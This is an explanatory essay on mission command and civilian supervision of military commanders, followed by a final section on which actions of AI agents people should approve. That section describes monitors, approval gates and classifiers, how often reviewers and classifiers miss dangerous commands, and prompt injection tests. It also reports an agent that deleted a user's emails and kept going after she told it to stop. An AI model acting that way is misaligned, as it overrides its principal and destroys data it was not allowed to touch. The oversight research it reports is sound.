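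Interest in mission command revived after Iraq and Afghanistan, where centralized control had failed to keep up with the fighting, according to War on the Rocks. General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, published a white paper on mission command in 2012. The Army soon used the phrase for a philosophy, a staff function and a command system. The Army narrowed the meaning in August 2019, according to *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* (Stenson and Crisco, 2019).

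The 2019 edition still appears to be in force as of October 2026. An unofficial draft guide from the USAREUR-AF Operational Data Team (2026), part of the Army's command for Europe and Africa, lists a 2025 operations manual as the latest revision in the same series. The Army is revising other doctrine to include lessons from drone warfare, according to the U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve 'drone dominance'* (2026).

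Two documents bear indirectly on delegation. DVIDS's *ADN 1-26 Evolving the Command Post to Employ C2 Nodes* (2026) describes a plan to split large headquarters, which are easy to find and hit, into small dispersed groups. A smaller staff has fewer people to direct details. The U.S. Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026), guidance issued in October, warns that constant observation and deadlier weapons leave less time to decide. Generals could respond by delegating more or by building faster networks for themselves.

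### What has to be in place first

On the night of July 9, 1943, winds of up to 40 knots scattered roughly 3,400 American paratroopers over Sicily, far from their drop zones. Their detailed instructions were useless, but they knew they were there to protect the seaborne landing. Small groups cut telephone lines, set up roadblocks and attacked whatever enemy positions they found. Some German reports put the paratroopers' numbers at ten times the real figure.

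The paratroopers could do this because they were well trained and understood the purpose. Less competent soldiers with the same freedom might simply have been lost. The Army chose the story for its manual because it ended well, so the story shows that mission command can work, but not how often.

Subordinates also need to trust that their commander will support them when an honest decision turns out badly. Under the Army's 1941 field manual, inaction deserved harsher censure than an error of judgment. The 2019 manual quotes that rule with approval, but its own guidance is for commanders to underwrite good-faith mistakes "in training, before the unit is committed to combat." A cautious officer could take this to mean that commanders won't forgive such mistakes in combat.

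This precondition is hard to reconcile with Feaver's model, in which officers obey partly because they expect punishment for shirking. Mission command works only if they don't expect punishment for honest mistakes, and a superior often can't tell an honest mistake from shirking. Officers learn to wait for orders if every failure is punished, but excusing every failure protects those who weren't trying. Working together for a long time helps, because the superior learns how an officer behaves when things go wrong.

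Armies also have to practice delegation in peacetime. Student projects at the Army War College found that excessive bureaucracy on home bases inhibited mission command, according to War Room, the college's online journal. In 2002 Leonard Wong, a researcher at the college, calculated that company commanders had 297 days of mandatory training to fit into 256 available days. A captain in that position has almost nothing left to decide, and may learn to report training as complete when it wasn't.

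Eitan Shamir's book *Transforming Command* (2011) compares how the American, British and Israeli armies adopted the German idea of mission command. Practice fell short of doctrine in all three, which he attributes largely to their cultures. The US Army, for example, had long treated command as a kind of management. Israeli officers had a tradition of improvising, but years of policing the occupied territories accustomed their superiors to supervising small incidents closely. Three armies are too few to separate the effects of culture from those of the wars each fought, but the Israeli case suggests that an army can lose the habit of delegating.

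### Why networks pull the other way

The US Army wants information to reach the lowest possible level, because subordinates who know the situation make better decisions. The communications links that carry this information down to a platoon also carry the platoon's position, messages and video back up, so a general can now see a mistake as it happens instead of learning of it the next morning.

A colonel finds it hard to leave a platoon alone because he is responsible for what it does. If a lieutenant attacks the wrong house, investigators will ask why the colonel who had the video did not stop him, but nobody will ask about the good decisions that lieutenants failed to make because they were waiting for the colonel. Each intervention can therefore make sense for the colonel even if the habit is bad for the army.

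A colonel can't direct every platoon in a brigade. If there are 30 platoons and each faces a decision every ten minutes, the colonel would have to make 180 decisions an hour, or one every 20 seconds. In practice the colonel will direct whichever platoon is on the screen and neglect the others, including some that need help more.

Distant superiors also send orders to protect themselves. Roger McDermott describes a case from 1915 in the Modern War Institute's *Drones Have Changed the Battlefield. They Have Not Solved the Command Problem*. Aleksandr Svechin, who commanded a Russian regiment, received an order to stay forward and support a neighboring corps hours after he had begun withdrawing. Headquarters then rebuked him for not carrying it out. When Svechin confronted his division commander, the commander approved of what he had done. The staff had written the rebuke mainly to cover the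 headquarters in its dealings with another formation. Faster communications would have delivered the order in time, but they would not have removed the headquarters' motive for protecting itself.

*Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* proposes using AI to condense battlefield information while preserving the autonomy of frontline commanders. But a superior could use the same condensed information to monitor more platoons at once.

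### Drone video in Ukraine

Commanders in Ukraine face this pressure on a large scale. McDermott points out that a brigade commander with live drone video can watch events that only a battalion, company or platoon commander would once have seen, and can send instructions almost at once. UnHerd describes a Ukrainian brigade commander in a bunker, barking voice messages into his phone in front of screens that showed 20 kilometers of trenches. A visitor could not easily tell whether a commander in his position was telling a platoon where to move or only asking a battalion for news.

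Some complaints about interference also concern the highest level of command. *Micromanagement by General Staff and Commander-in-Chief Syrskyi is hindering effective command* (Kyrylenko and Romanenko, 2025) cites military sources who blamed General Oleksandr Syrskyi and the General Staff for slowing critical decisions and weakening Ukraine's positions by interfering in the work of headquarters that were supposed to use their knowledge of local conditions to manage the fighting. The sources may have had their own quarrels with Syrskyi, and the interference they describe does not depend on drones.

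Some Ukrainian units have instead delegated more authority. In the 412th Nemesis Regiment, a drone unit, a man with civilian management experience ran a command post before he became an officer, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Fighting in the Matrix* (2025). The regiment grew out of the drone war and had few old habits to overcome.

Drones also weaken the original argument for mission command. Moltke delegated because the officer on the spot knew more than headquarters did. Two soldiers in a trench under attack may not be able to raise their heads, while a commander ten kilometers away can see the attackers approaching by drone. If the soldiers are also new and poorly trained, direct instructions may save their lives. The commander still can't tell how exhausted they are or whether they trust their sergeant. If jamming cuts the link, soldiers who have only followed instructions will not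 know what to do.

### Where armies keep decisions at the top

The Army advises commanders to adjust their control to the situation, tightening it when the risk is high, the law is unclear, or units are poorly trained or new to each other. An air assault needs exact timing while the helicopters fly and land, but much less once the troops are on the ground. Units pursuing a retreating enemy need wide freedom throughout.

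Scarce aircraft are a stronger case for centralization. Suppose four brigades each control six attack aircraft, and the enemy attacks only one brigade. Six aircraft defend it while the other 18 sit mostly idle. A single air commander could send all 24. American ground commanders in North Africa tied up aircraft this way early in 1943, and the Army afterwards put one air officer in control. Only the choice of where to send crews is centralized, and they still decide much about how to carry out an attack.

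Cyber operations raise legal and political problems that a local commander may not see. An attack on a foreign server could expose an intelligence agency that was secretly reading it, or affect Americans' data. Major Sean Zehtab writes in the *Harvard National Security Journal* that a single operation could require military approval, the agreement of other agencies, and reports to Congress. A law for fiscal year 2018 requires notice to Congress within 48 hours after a sensitive cyber operation.

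Zehtab thinks this arrangement discourages bold action without protecting civil liberties well, because the reviewers are too far from the work. He prefers the review board at US Special Operations Command, which has its own lawyer and reports directly to the four-star commander. It inspects units periodically and investigates violations afterwards. That may be enough when a mistake would be small, but it can't undo an attack that has damaged a foreign hospital.

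Almost every argument for delegation fails for nuclear weapons. An officer's better view of the local battle matters little when one shot could start a war that destroys the country, leaving nobody able to learn from the mistake. In the United States, only the president may order their use. But complete centralization might let an enemy prevent retaliation by killing a few people in Washington. President Eisenhower gave some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him.

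## Judging whether close monitoring repaid its cost

A fair judgment of close monitoring has to look at the particular decisions that the supervisor changed, because a war's outcome doesn't reliably show whether the supervision was sensible. Many officers judge mainly by who won. They treat the lunches at which Johnson chose bombing targets in Vietnam as proof that close monitoring does harm, and the 1991 Gulf War as proof that civilian restraint works.

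### Four questions about a case

1. What did the supervisor know that the commander did not?
2. What did the supervisor change?
3. How much time and performance did the change cost?
4. What would probably have happened otherwise?

When Johnson delayed the strikes on North Vietnam's oil tanks, he knew more than his commanders about the peace envoy and the likely Soviet reaction. The delay wasted much of the strikes' value but probably did not change the course of the war, because tankers would have kept arriving anyway.

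Cases like this draw attention to the decisions that supervisors change, but much of the loss can come from delays to the ones they approve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that civilians review 100 targets and refuse ten. Six refusals each prevent 5 points of harm, and the other four each give up a strike worth 3 points, for a net gain of 30 − 12 = 18 points. If review also delays the decision on every target, and each delay loses 0.1 points, the delays lose 10 points. Meetings lose another 4, which leaves a net gain of 4. If each delay loses 0.2 points instead, the result is a net loss of 6, even though most of the refusals were right.

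The last question is the hardest, because much of the evidence comes from people with reputations to protect. Mara Karlin, a former Pentagon official, describes the problem in a chapter that the National Defense University assigns to senior officers. She asked cadets at a military academy whom they blamed for the Iraq War. The cadets, most of whom had been in kindergarten in 2003, named Rumsfeld and two of his civilian deputies but no generals.

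### Why closely monitored operations look worse

Leaders watch the riskiest operations most closely, and those operations fail more often no matter who supervises them. Because of this selection problem, poor results under close monitoring do not show that the monitoring caused the failures.

Suppose there are 50 hard operations and 50 easy ones, and close monitoring lowers the chance of failure by 10 percentage points in both groups. Leaders closely monitor 40 of the hard operations and 10 of the easy ones.

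| | Closely monitored | Left alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard operations | 20 of 40 fail (50 percent) | 6 of 10 fail (60 percent) |
| Easy operations | 1 of 10 fails (10 percent) | 8 of 40 fail (20 percent) |
| All operations | 21 of 50 fail (42 percent) | 14 of 50 fail (28 percent) |

Close monitoring helped in every kind of operation, but someone who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that it makes failure 50 percent more likely.

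Political weakness may add to the problem. If Chávez and Gannon are right that presidents interfere more when the public disapproves of them, some of that interference will come in wars already going badly. Leaders also loosen control when the danger falls, as Nixon did in 1972 after improving relations with China and the Soviet Union. That makes light supervision look better than it is.

Comparing similar operations that were supervised differently helps show whether close monitoring was worthwhile. In Kosovo, the commanding general could eventually approve strikes on fixed targets where planners expected fewer than 20 civilian casualties. Targets with estimates of 18 and 21 are much alike, but only the second needed higher approval, so a researcher could compare what happened to targets just above and just below the limit. This comparison could mislead if planners lowered their estimates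 to stay under 20.

### Cohen's unequal dialogue

The best-known case for civilian involvement is Eliot Cohen's *Supreme Command*, which President Bush read on vacation in 2002, according to PBS's *Supreme Command*. Cohen studied Abraham Lincoln, the French premier Georges Clemenceau in the First World War, Winston Churchill, and David Ben-Gurion, Israel's leader in the war of 1948. All four constantly questioned their generals on tactics and equipment as well as strategy. Cohen calls the relationship an unequal dialogue, in which both sides argue bluntly but only the civilian has final authority. He told a Harvard audience that it was "not about bullying or intimidation," according to The Harvard Crimson (2002). None of the four simply dictated to subordinates, and all promoted men who disagreed with them, according to Claremont Review of Books' *Supreme Command*.

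Cohen's chapter on Lincoln starts with a letter of April 1864, in which Lincoln told Grant, who had just taken command of all the Union armies, that he neither knew nor sought to know the particulars of Grant's plans. Cohen thinks this letter, often quoted as a model of leaving generals alone, is misleading. A year earlier the War Department had sent Charles Dana, a former newspaper editor, to Grant's headquarters to report on him, and Lincoln trusted Grant partly because of those reports.

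Lincoln also kept checking. In July 1864 a Confederate force under Jubal Early came down the Shenandoah Valley and reached the edge of Washington. Grant, who was besieging Petersburg more than 100 miles to the south, ordered General Philip Sheridan to get south of Early and follow him to the death. Lincoln telegraphed Grant on August 3 that this was exactly right, but that nobody in Washington had any such idea and it would not happen "unless you watch it every day, and hour, and force it." Grant set off within hours and put Sheridan in charge in the field. By late October Sheridan had beaten Early in three battles.

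Lincoln's telegram does well on all four questions. He read the army's dispatches in Washington, so he could see that the staff there did not share Grant's purpose. He left the plan alone and only told Grant to supervise it himself, which took a few days of Grant's time. If he had not sent it, the generals around Washington would probably have kept chasing Early without catching him.

Lincoln did worse in the same valley two years earlier. In May 1862 he tried to trap Stonewall Jackson by directing three commands by telegraph. Jackson escaped, and one of the Union forces Lincoln had diverted could no longer help attack Richmond. This time Lincoln was judging roads, weather and marching speed from far away, and the commanders knew more about all three.

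As Blankshain points out, Cohen chose cases in which involvement had gone well, and his four leaders were exceptional. The Hoover Institution reports his view that the wars would have turned out very differently without their involvement, but four victories cannot establish that. Some leaders who lost wars also monitored their armies closely. Jefferson Davis, the Confederate president, had graduated from West Point and served as US secretary of war, so he knew far more about armies than Lincoln did. In July 1864 he replaced the cautious general defending Atlanta with an aggressive one, who attacked, suffered heavy losses and lost the city. Hitler took personal command of the German army in December 1941 and repeatedly forbade retreats. To measure the effect of close involvement, Cohen would also have needed to study defeats and leaders who stayed out.

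Payne (2023) raises a different objection in *Bargaining with the Military*. Cohen's leaders were able and willing to overrule or dismiss generals, which he attributes largely to courage, but many presidents are too politically vulnerable to do so. Payne cites an estimate that military opposition can lower public support for a proposed use of force by as much as 7 percent, and a survey in which 83 percent of civilians thought a wartime president should basically follow the generals' advice. Overruling officers therefore does political damage that a historian would miss by counting only time and performance when answering the four questions.

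### The Iraq surge

The 2007 surge in Iraq is a rare recent case in which a president overrode most of his senior officers and the immediate results were good. By 2006 Iraq was close to civil war. General George Casey, the American commander, was handing security over to Iraqi forces and expected political progress to reduce the violence. In January 2007 Bush instead sent five more brigades to protect the population. He had already replaced Rumsfeld, and he replaced Casey with General Petraeus.

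Michael Desch claimed that his division of labor between civilians and officers was "conducive to good civil-military relations as well as to sound policy decisions" (quoted in Foreign Policy Research Institute, *Dereliction of Duty Redux*, 2007). In *Salute and Disobey?* (Myers, Kohn and colleagues, 2007), Kohn and Richard Myers, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, accused Desch of important errors of fact and interpretation.

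In *The Right to Be Right*, Feaver (2011) used the surge to test both camps. Bush's key commanders recommended against the surge, so it would not have happened if he had deferred to them. If he had simply overridden them, Feaver thinks the generals might have revolted and destroyed the surge's political support at home. Bush did something in between, taking advice from officers outside the chain of command, such as the retired general Jack Keane, and promising the Joint Chiefs a larger Army and Marine Corps. Payne calls this kind of bargaining horse-trading and counts it among the ways presidents avoid an open break with the military.

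Feaver is not neutral, because he worked on the National Security Council staff during the review that produced the surge. He also relied partly on anonymous interviews that other scholars cannot check. Duck of Minerva's *Social Science and Bush Policy Towards Iraq* (2011) objects that he studied only one decision and so missed the chance to explain how presidents generally make decisions about troops. Desch and another scholar, Richard Betts, also replied to him in *Civilians, Soldiers, and the Iraq Surge Decision* (2011).

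The surge is a weaker test of Desch's view than it first appears. Desch leaves strategy to civilians, and the choice between handing over security and protecting the population is arguably strategic. Officers also disagreed with one another. In the article that the National Defense University reprints, Feaver and Kohn note that distinguished officers advised Bush on both sides, and they compare him to Lincoln, who had to decide which generals to listen to.

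It is also unclear how much of the improvement the surge caused. American deaths fell from about 900 in 2007 to just over 300 in 2008. But Sunni tribes in Anbar province had begun turning against al-Qaeda in 2006, before the extra brigades arrived, and sectarian killing had already emptied some mixed neighborhoods of Baghdad. Rumsfeld, who had a stake in the question, argued in an article reposted as Hot Air's *My role in the surge* (2008) that troop numbers had twice come close to surge levels in 2005 without lasting effect, because many Sunnis still sheltered insurgents.

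Stephen Biddle, Jeffrey Friedman and Jacob Shapiro argued in 2012 that the surge and the Sunni groups worked only in combination. In *Assessing the Synergy Thesis in Iraq*, an exchange in the journal *International Security*, critics replied that violence followed the expected pattern, rising before the Sunni groups formed and dropping soon afterwards, in only two of the four Baghdad neighborhoods they examined.

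Though Bush knew Baghdad no better than Casey did, he knew how much political risk he would accept to avoid defeat, and no general could decide that for him. Overriding his officers led to the deadliest year of the war for American troops and longer tours for the Army. If the combination of troops and tribes mattered, the gain in security probably justified that harm.

According to AUSA's *A Lesson of the Iraq War and the Surge*, the surge's wider aim was to reduce violence so that reconciliation could begin and produce a more inclusive government. Interviews discussed in War on the Rocks suggest that the planners thought Iraqi politics could wait until the violence fell. Reconciliation never went far, and the Islamic State seized Mosul in 2014.

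The surge says little about approving targets or rewriting orders. Bush changed the strategy and the commander, then left Petraeus to run the campaign.

### Armies controlled to prevent coups

Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) compares armies whose rulers feared them with armies whose rulers did not. It pairs North Vietnam with South Vietnam, and Iraq with Iran in their war of 1980 to 1988. A ruler who fears a coup tends to promote officers for loyalty, restrict realistic training, centralize command, and stop units from sharing information. Each measure makes it harder for officers to plot or fight together.

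Iraq is the most useful case because its practices changed partway through its war with Iran. Saddam Hussein controlled his army tightly at first, and it performed badly despite plenty of modern equipment. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986, he feared losing the war more than he feared his generals. He promoted more officers on merit, let some units train properly, and gave commanders more freedom. In April 1988 those units retook Faw in under two days. Because the army, country and enemy were the same, this is better evidence than a comparison of two countries. But Iran was exhausted by then, and Iraq was using chemical weapons and American intelligence.

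North Vietnam's army fought well although the Communist Party kept political officers in its units, so political control does not always ruin an army. Chávez and Gannon draw a similar point from Talmadge, that what matters most is why and how leaders intervene. Saddam's early controls were meant to stop officers from cooperating, while Johnson's were meant to limit a war and never stopped pilots from training or generals from talking to one another. The harm Talmadge describes is therefore a poor guide to what a democracy loses when a president approves targets, though a better one to what happens when a leader promotes commanders for loyalty.

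### How the measures change the fighting

Judging a campaign requires a measure of success, but officers who know the measure may start to pursue the measure itself. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Performance Measurement in Military Operations*, show that a measure can inform leaders well and still give officers bad incentives, or the reverse.

In the example, the enemy is either weak or strong, and the commander knows which. He should attack a weak enemy directly and a strong one indirectly. The leaders see only the score and can end the war once they are sure the real value is at least 10.

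| Enemy | Attack | Real value | Measure 1 | Measure 2 | Measure 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | Direct | 20 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Weak | Indirect | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Strong | Direct | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Strong | Indirect | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A commander who wants the highest score on measure 1 always chooses the right attack. But he scores 1 either way, so the leaders cannot tell a value of 20 from a value of 5, and they go on fighting a war they may have already won. On measure 2 he always chooses the wrong attack, but the leaders can work out exactly how strong the enemy is. Measure 3 is a compromise. The commander attacks a weak enemy correctly and scores 2, so the leaders know they have succeeded. Against a strong enemy he scores 1 whatever he does.

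Some officers pursue the real goal whatever they are measured on. Blanken and Lepore think this was true of Americans in the Second World War, when soldiers served until the war ended and could get home by winning it. In Vietnam most served one-year tours, and career officers needed good results during theirs. McNamara had asked for counts of enemy dead, so units focused on killing the enemy, which worked against the aim of winning over the population. General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, commended one brigade for killing 128 people at My Lai, who turned out to be civilians.

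Leaders who don't know whether their officers are pursuing the goal or the body count will be too optimistic if it is the count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a body count of 1,000 corresponds to 10 points of real progress if officers are pursuing the goal, and 4 if they are pursuing the count. Leaders who think the two equally likely will expect 7 points, which is 3 too many if the officers are pursuing the count. Official figures in December 1966 showed that the enemy was losing men faster than he could replace them. In late 1967, about two months before the Tet Offensive began, Westmoreland was telling the public that the end was in sight.

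The two wars differed in many other ways, so they illustrate the argument without proving it. Blanken and Lepore's model also leaves out officers' inflation of the counts, which could by itself explain much of the optimism. Their advice is still useful. Leaders should look for a measure that responds to the commander's choices the way the political goal does, rather than just collect more data.

Supervision is hard to judge when officers adapt to the measure of success. If civilians approve targets one by one and judge the campaign by how many targets aircraft hit, officers will propose targets that are easy to approve and easy to hit, and the supervision will look successful. Clark's staff came close to this during the Kosovo war when they searched for 2,000 targets because he had asked for 2,000.

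### Conditions that favor close monitoring

Close monitoring is most likely to be worthwhile when the political stakes are high, the action is irreversible, civilian leaders have better information than the commander, and there is time to decide. The entries below are judgments about the five campaigns.

| Campaign | Political stakes | Hard to reverse | What leaders knew better | Time to decide | Where close monitoring made sense |
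| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North Vietnam, 1965–68 | War with China or the Soviet Union | A clash with either | Diplomacy | Weeks for fixed targets | Border zones and ports, but not bomb loads |
| Gulf War, 1991 | The coalition and Iraq's future | The timing of the ceasefire | Israel, and the aims of the peace | Months before, hours at the end | The ground plan and the ceasefire terms |
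| Kosovo, 1999 | Unity of the alliance | Civilian deaths | What allies would accept | Days, though review often took two weeks | Sensitive targets, but not parts of one refinery |
| Counterterrorism strikes | Relations with other governments | A killing | Diplomacy, but not who was in the car | Weeks for a name, minutes for a shot | Approving names in advance |
| Iraq, 2003 | Starting a war and holding the country | The invasion | Diplomacy, but not which units needed which trucks | Months | The date and total force, but not the order of units |

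No campaign met all four conditions as a whole, but each included some decisions that did. Leaders therefore have to choose which decisions to supervise closely instead of setting one level of supervision for the whole campaign.

The conditions also depend on one another. An irreversible act is a reason for review only if the reviewers can catch the mistake, which they could not do before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Better information matters only if it arrives before the decision. When the stakes are high and there will be no time for review during the operation, leaders can still decide in advance, as they did for the Iran hostage rescue.

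## Choosing which actions of an AI agent a person must approve

An AI agent is an AI system that takes many steps to complete a task, such as writing a program or paying a company's suppliers. The person who assigns the task, called the principal, has to decide which actions need their approval. President Johnson made a similar choice when he reserved decisions about fixed targets in North Vietnam for himself and let pilots choose targets along the roads. An AI agent can request hundreds of decisions in one working session, so its principal runs out of attention much sooner than a president does.

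### Six ways to supervise

Suppose a business owner has an AI agent that reads suppliers' invoices, records them in a spreadsheet and sends totals to an outside auditor. The owner could use one or more of these forms of supervision.

| Form | What the owner does |
| --- | --- |
| Approve each action | Confirms every file it opens, every cell it changes and every message it sends |
| Approve certain kinds | Confirms only payments and outgoing messages |
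| Set limits beforehand | Gives it no access to the bank account |
| Watch and interrupt | Follows its work on screen and stops it if something looks wrong |
| Sample afterwards | Compares 20 of last week's entries with the original invoices |
| Let software check first | Has a second program pass or block each action, and looks only at the doubtful ones |

Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. They found that the developers watched the AI agent and reviewed its work, but also supervised it in advance by restricting what it could do or planning the work with it.

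Limits set beforehand are reliable only if something enforces them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes an AI agent that began deleting messages from a safety researcher's real inbox, although she had told it to confirm before acting. It did not stop when she told it to. Giving the agent access to the email account without the power to delete would have prevented this. Enforced limits take work to maintain, however. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes, which are isolated environments for an AI agent, as safe but laborious because someone has to configure each new capability.

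*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement it calls an approval gate, in which software always blocks some actions, always allows others, and sends the rest to a person. The software sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it, which are also two of the conditions that favor close monitoring of a military campaign.

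### What people catch when they approve everything

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, asked by default for permission to run commands or change files. Users approved 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That alone does not show carelessness, since most of the commands were probably harmless. But users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Plans may be easier to judge than lines of code, or users may reject them because they want a different design, which has nothing to do with safety.

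Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command came early in a session, but about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own to lose, so a developer guarding a company's customer database might do better. Anthropic published the result in an announcement that it was replacing most of these requests with an automatic check, so it had a reason to welcome a low figure.

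Requests also fail because they are hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and found that human review contributed to 105. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests. In 31, the request did not show what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

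Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much it helps to give people better information. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful, and showed each volunteer one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
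| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People clearly approved fewer harmful requests when they had more information. Whether rearranging the information helps is uncertain, since the adjusted difference between the last two rows could be from about 20 points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. They might do worse at work, where far fewer than half of requests are harmful and reviewers have less reason to be suspicious.

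Reviewers may also miss problems without realizing it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent whose code was correct, visibly broken or silently flawed. According to a summary in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the reviewers were confident even as they missed the silent flaws, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a fault.

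### When the work outgrows the reviewers

Programmers normally read one another's proposed code changes, called pull requests, before a company accepts them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests.

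The company reached the target after ten months, when AI was writing about 90 percent of the pull requests. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025 but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share with a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

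The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, which suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse. But a reversal count doesn't capture security holes or code that becomes harder to maintain, which might take years to appear. The company was also an unusually favorable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. The pattern is similar in open-source projects, where most pull requests that people made with AI closed without explicit review, according to *On Autopilot?* (2026).

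More accurate AI agents may not solve the problem. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a government agency that receives three times as many applications because AI makes them easier to write, while better screening halves its error rate. Harmful approvals still rise by half (3 × 0.5 = 1.5). Inspectors are also more likely to miss errors when errors are rare.

A longer queue can also make reviewers less careful. In the mathematical model in *Queue & AI* (2026), reviewers check a draft only if it looks risky enough to be worth their time. As the queue grows, they raise that threshold, and drafts they would have checked when the queue was shorter go through unread.

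Many organizations have avoided the problem by keeping tasks short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a 2025 study of 86 deployed systems, in which 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Short tasks limit the damage an AI agent can do, but they also give up much of the value of one that can work for hours.

### Reviewing only the riskiest requests

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI agent makes 200 requests a day and 2 of them are harmful. A reviewer who reads all 200 catches 30 percent of the harmful ones, or 0.6 a day. If software ranks the requests by risk, the reviewer needs to read only the 20 riskiest. Those 20 include 1.6 of the 2 harmful requests on average, and the reviewer, now less tired, catches 80 percent of them, or 1.28 a day, more than twice as many as before.

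Reviewing 20 requests instead of 200 saves less time if the reviewer takes longer over each one. At the speeds in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, 200 quick decisions would take about 54 minutes and 20 careful ones about 11, a fifth of the time. Reviewing fewer requests would also interfere less with useful work. With the best prompt, people refused 14 percent of harmless requests. At that rate, a reviewer of all 200 would wrongly refuse about 28 a day, while a reviewer of the top 20 would wrongly refuse two or three.

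The results depend on how well the software ranks requests. The next table keeps the 80 percent catch rate and varies how many harmful requests the software puts in the top 20.

| Harmful requests in the top 20 | Caught each day |
| --- | --- |
| 1.6 | 1.28 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 (no better than chance) | 0.16 |

For a reviewer who reads only the top 20 requests to catch as many harmful ones as by reading everything, the ranking has to put an average of at least 0.75 of the 2 harmful requests, or 37.5 percent, in the top 20. That is a fairly low bar. But if the ranking is no better than chance, the reviewer catches about a quarter as many as by reading everything, and feels more effective because there is time to study each request.

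The reviewer can guard against this by also reading 20 requests a day chosen at random from the other 180. This random sample contains about one harmful request a month if the ranking works as assumed, and about five if the ranking is no better than chance. Reading the sample prevents very little harm directly, but it helps the reviewer notice that the ranking has failed. It also doubles the number of requests the reviewer reads.

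*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), which simulates errors in American food-assistance payments, supports the idea. When AI flagged 60 percent of the detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions reached their accuracy target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 did by combining this with ordinary review. When AI flagged every detectable error, the numbers rose to 21 and 27. Adding ordinary review made the results less sensitive to the quality of the flagging, and it could find kinds of error that the software could not detect.

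Some systems' mistakes are also easier to pick out than others'. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's. A principal can therefore learn little from accuracy alone about how much reviewing an AI agent will need.

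The example also assumes that people review more carefully when they have fewer actions to review, and Yan's experiment gives some reason to doubt this. She had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise 18 actions in a simulated day, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action, others relied on a model to review the actions, and others set standing rules beforehand. They could set the rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data to "allow," "ask" or "never."

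Participants with standing rules faced 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but the share of overreaching actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than among those asked about every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came to them. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 and 15 ran automatically.

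People may have chosen "ask" because it felt cautious, then assumed an ordinary-looking request was part of the job. But the rules sorted actions by kind, not by how likely each one was to be harmful. Eighteen actions are also too few to tire anyone much, so the experiment doesn't test how much a reviewer who would otherwise face 200 actions would gain from reviewing fewer.

### Letting software check first

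Anthropic's automatic check is a classifier, a model that reads each action before it happens and allows or blocks it. It is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. If it blocks three in a row, or 20 in one session, a person takes over the approvals.

The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89 percent, and did equally well late in a session. Adding a human reviewer would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6 percent, because the testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, so the testers and the classifier apparently tended to miss the same commands.

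The developer Simon Willison accepts that software is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands still got through. In the example with 2 harmful requests a day, that would be about one every four or five days. He worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the AI agent reads. Anthropic commissioned a test of this from Trajectory Labs, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against its models with the automatic check on. But only 0.09 percent succeeded against its latest models with no check, so the result is mostly due to the models rather than the check.

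Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own mode, so this comparison has the same selection problem as comparing closely and lightly supervised military operations. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

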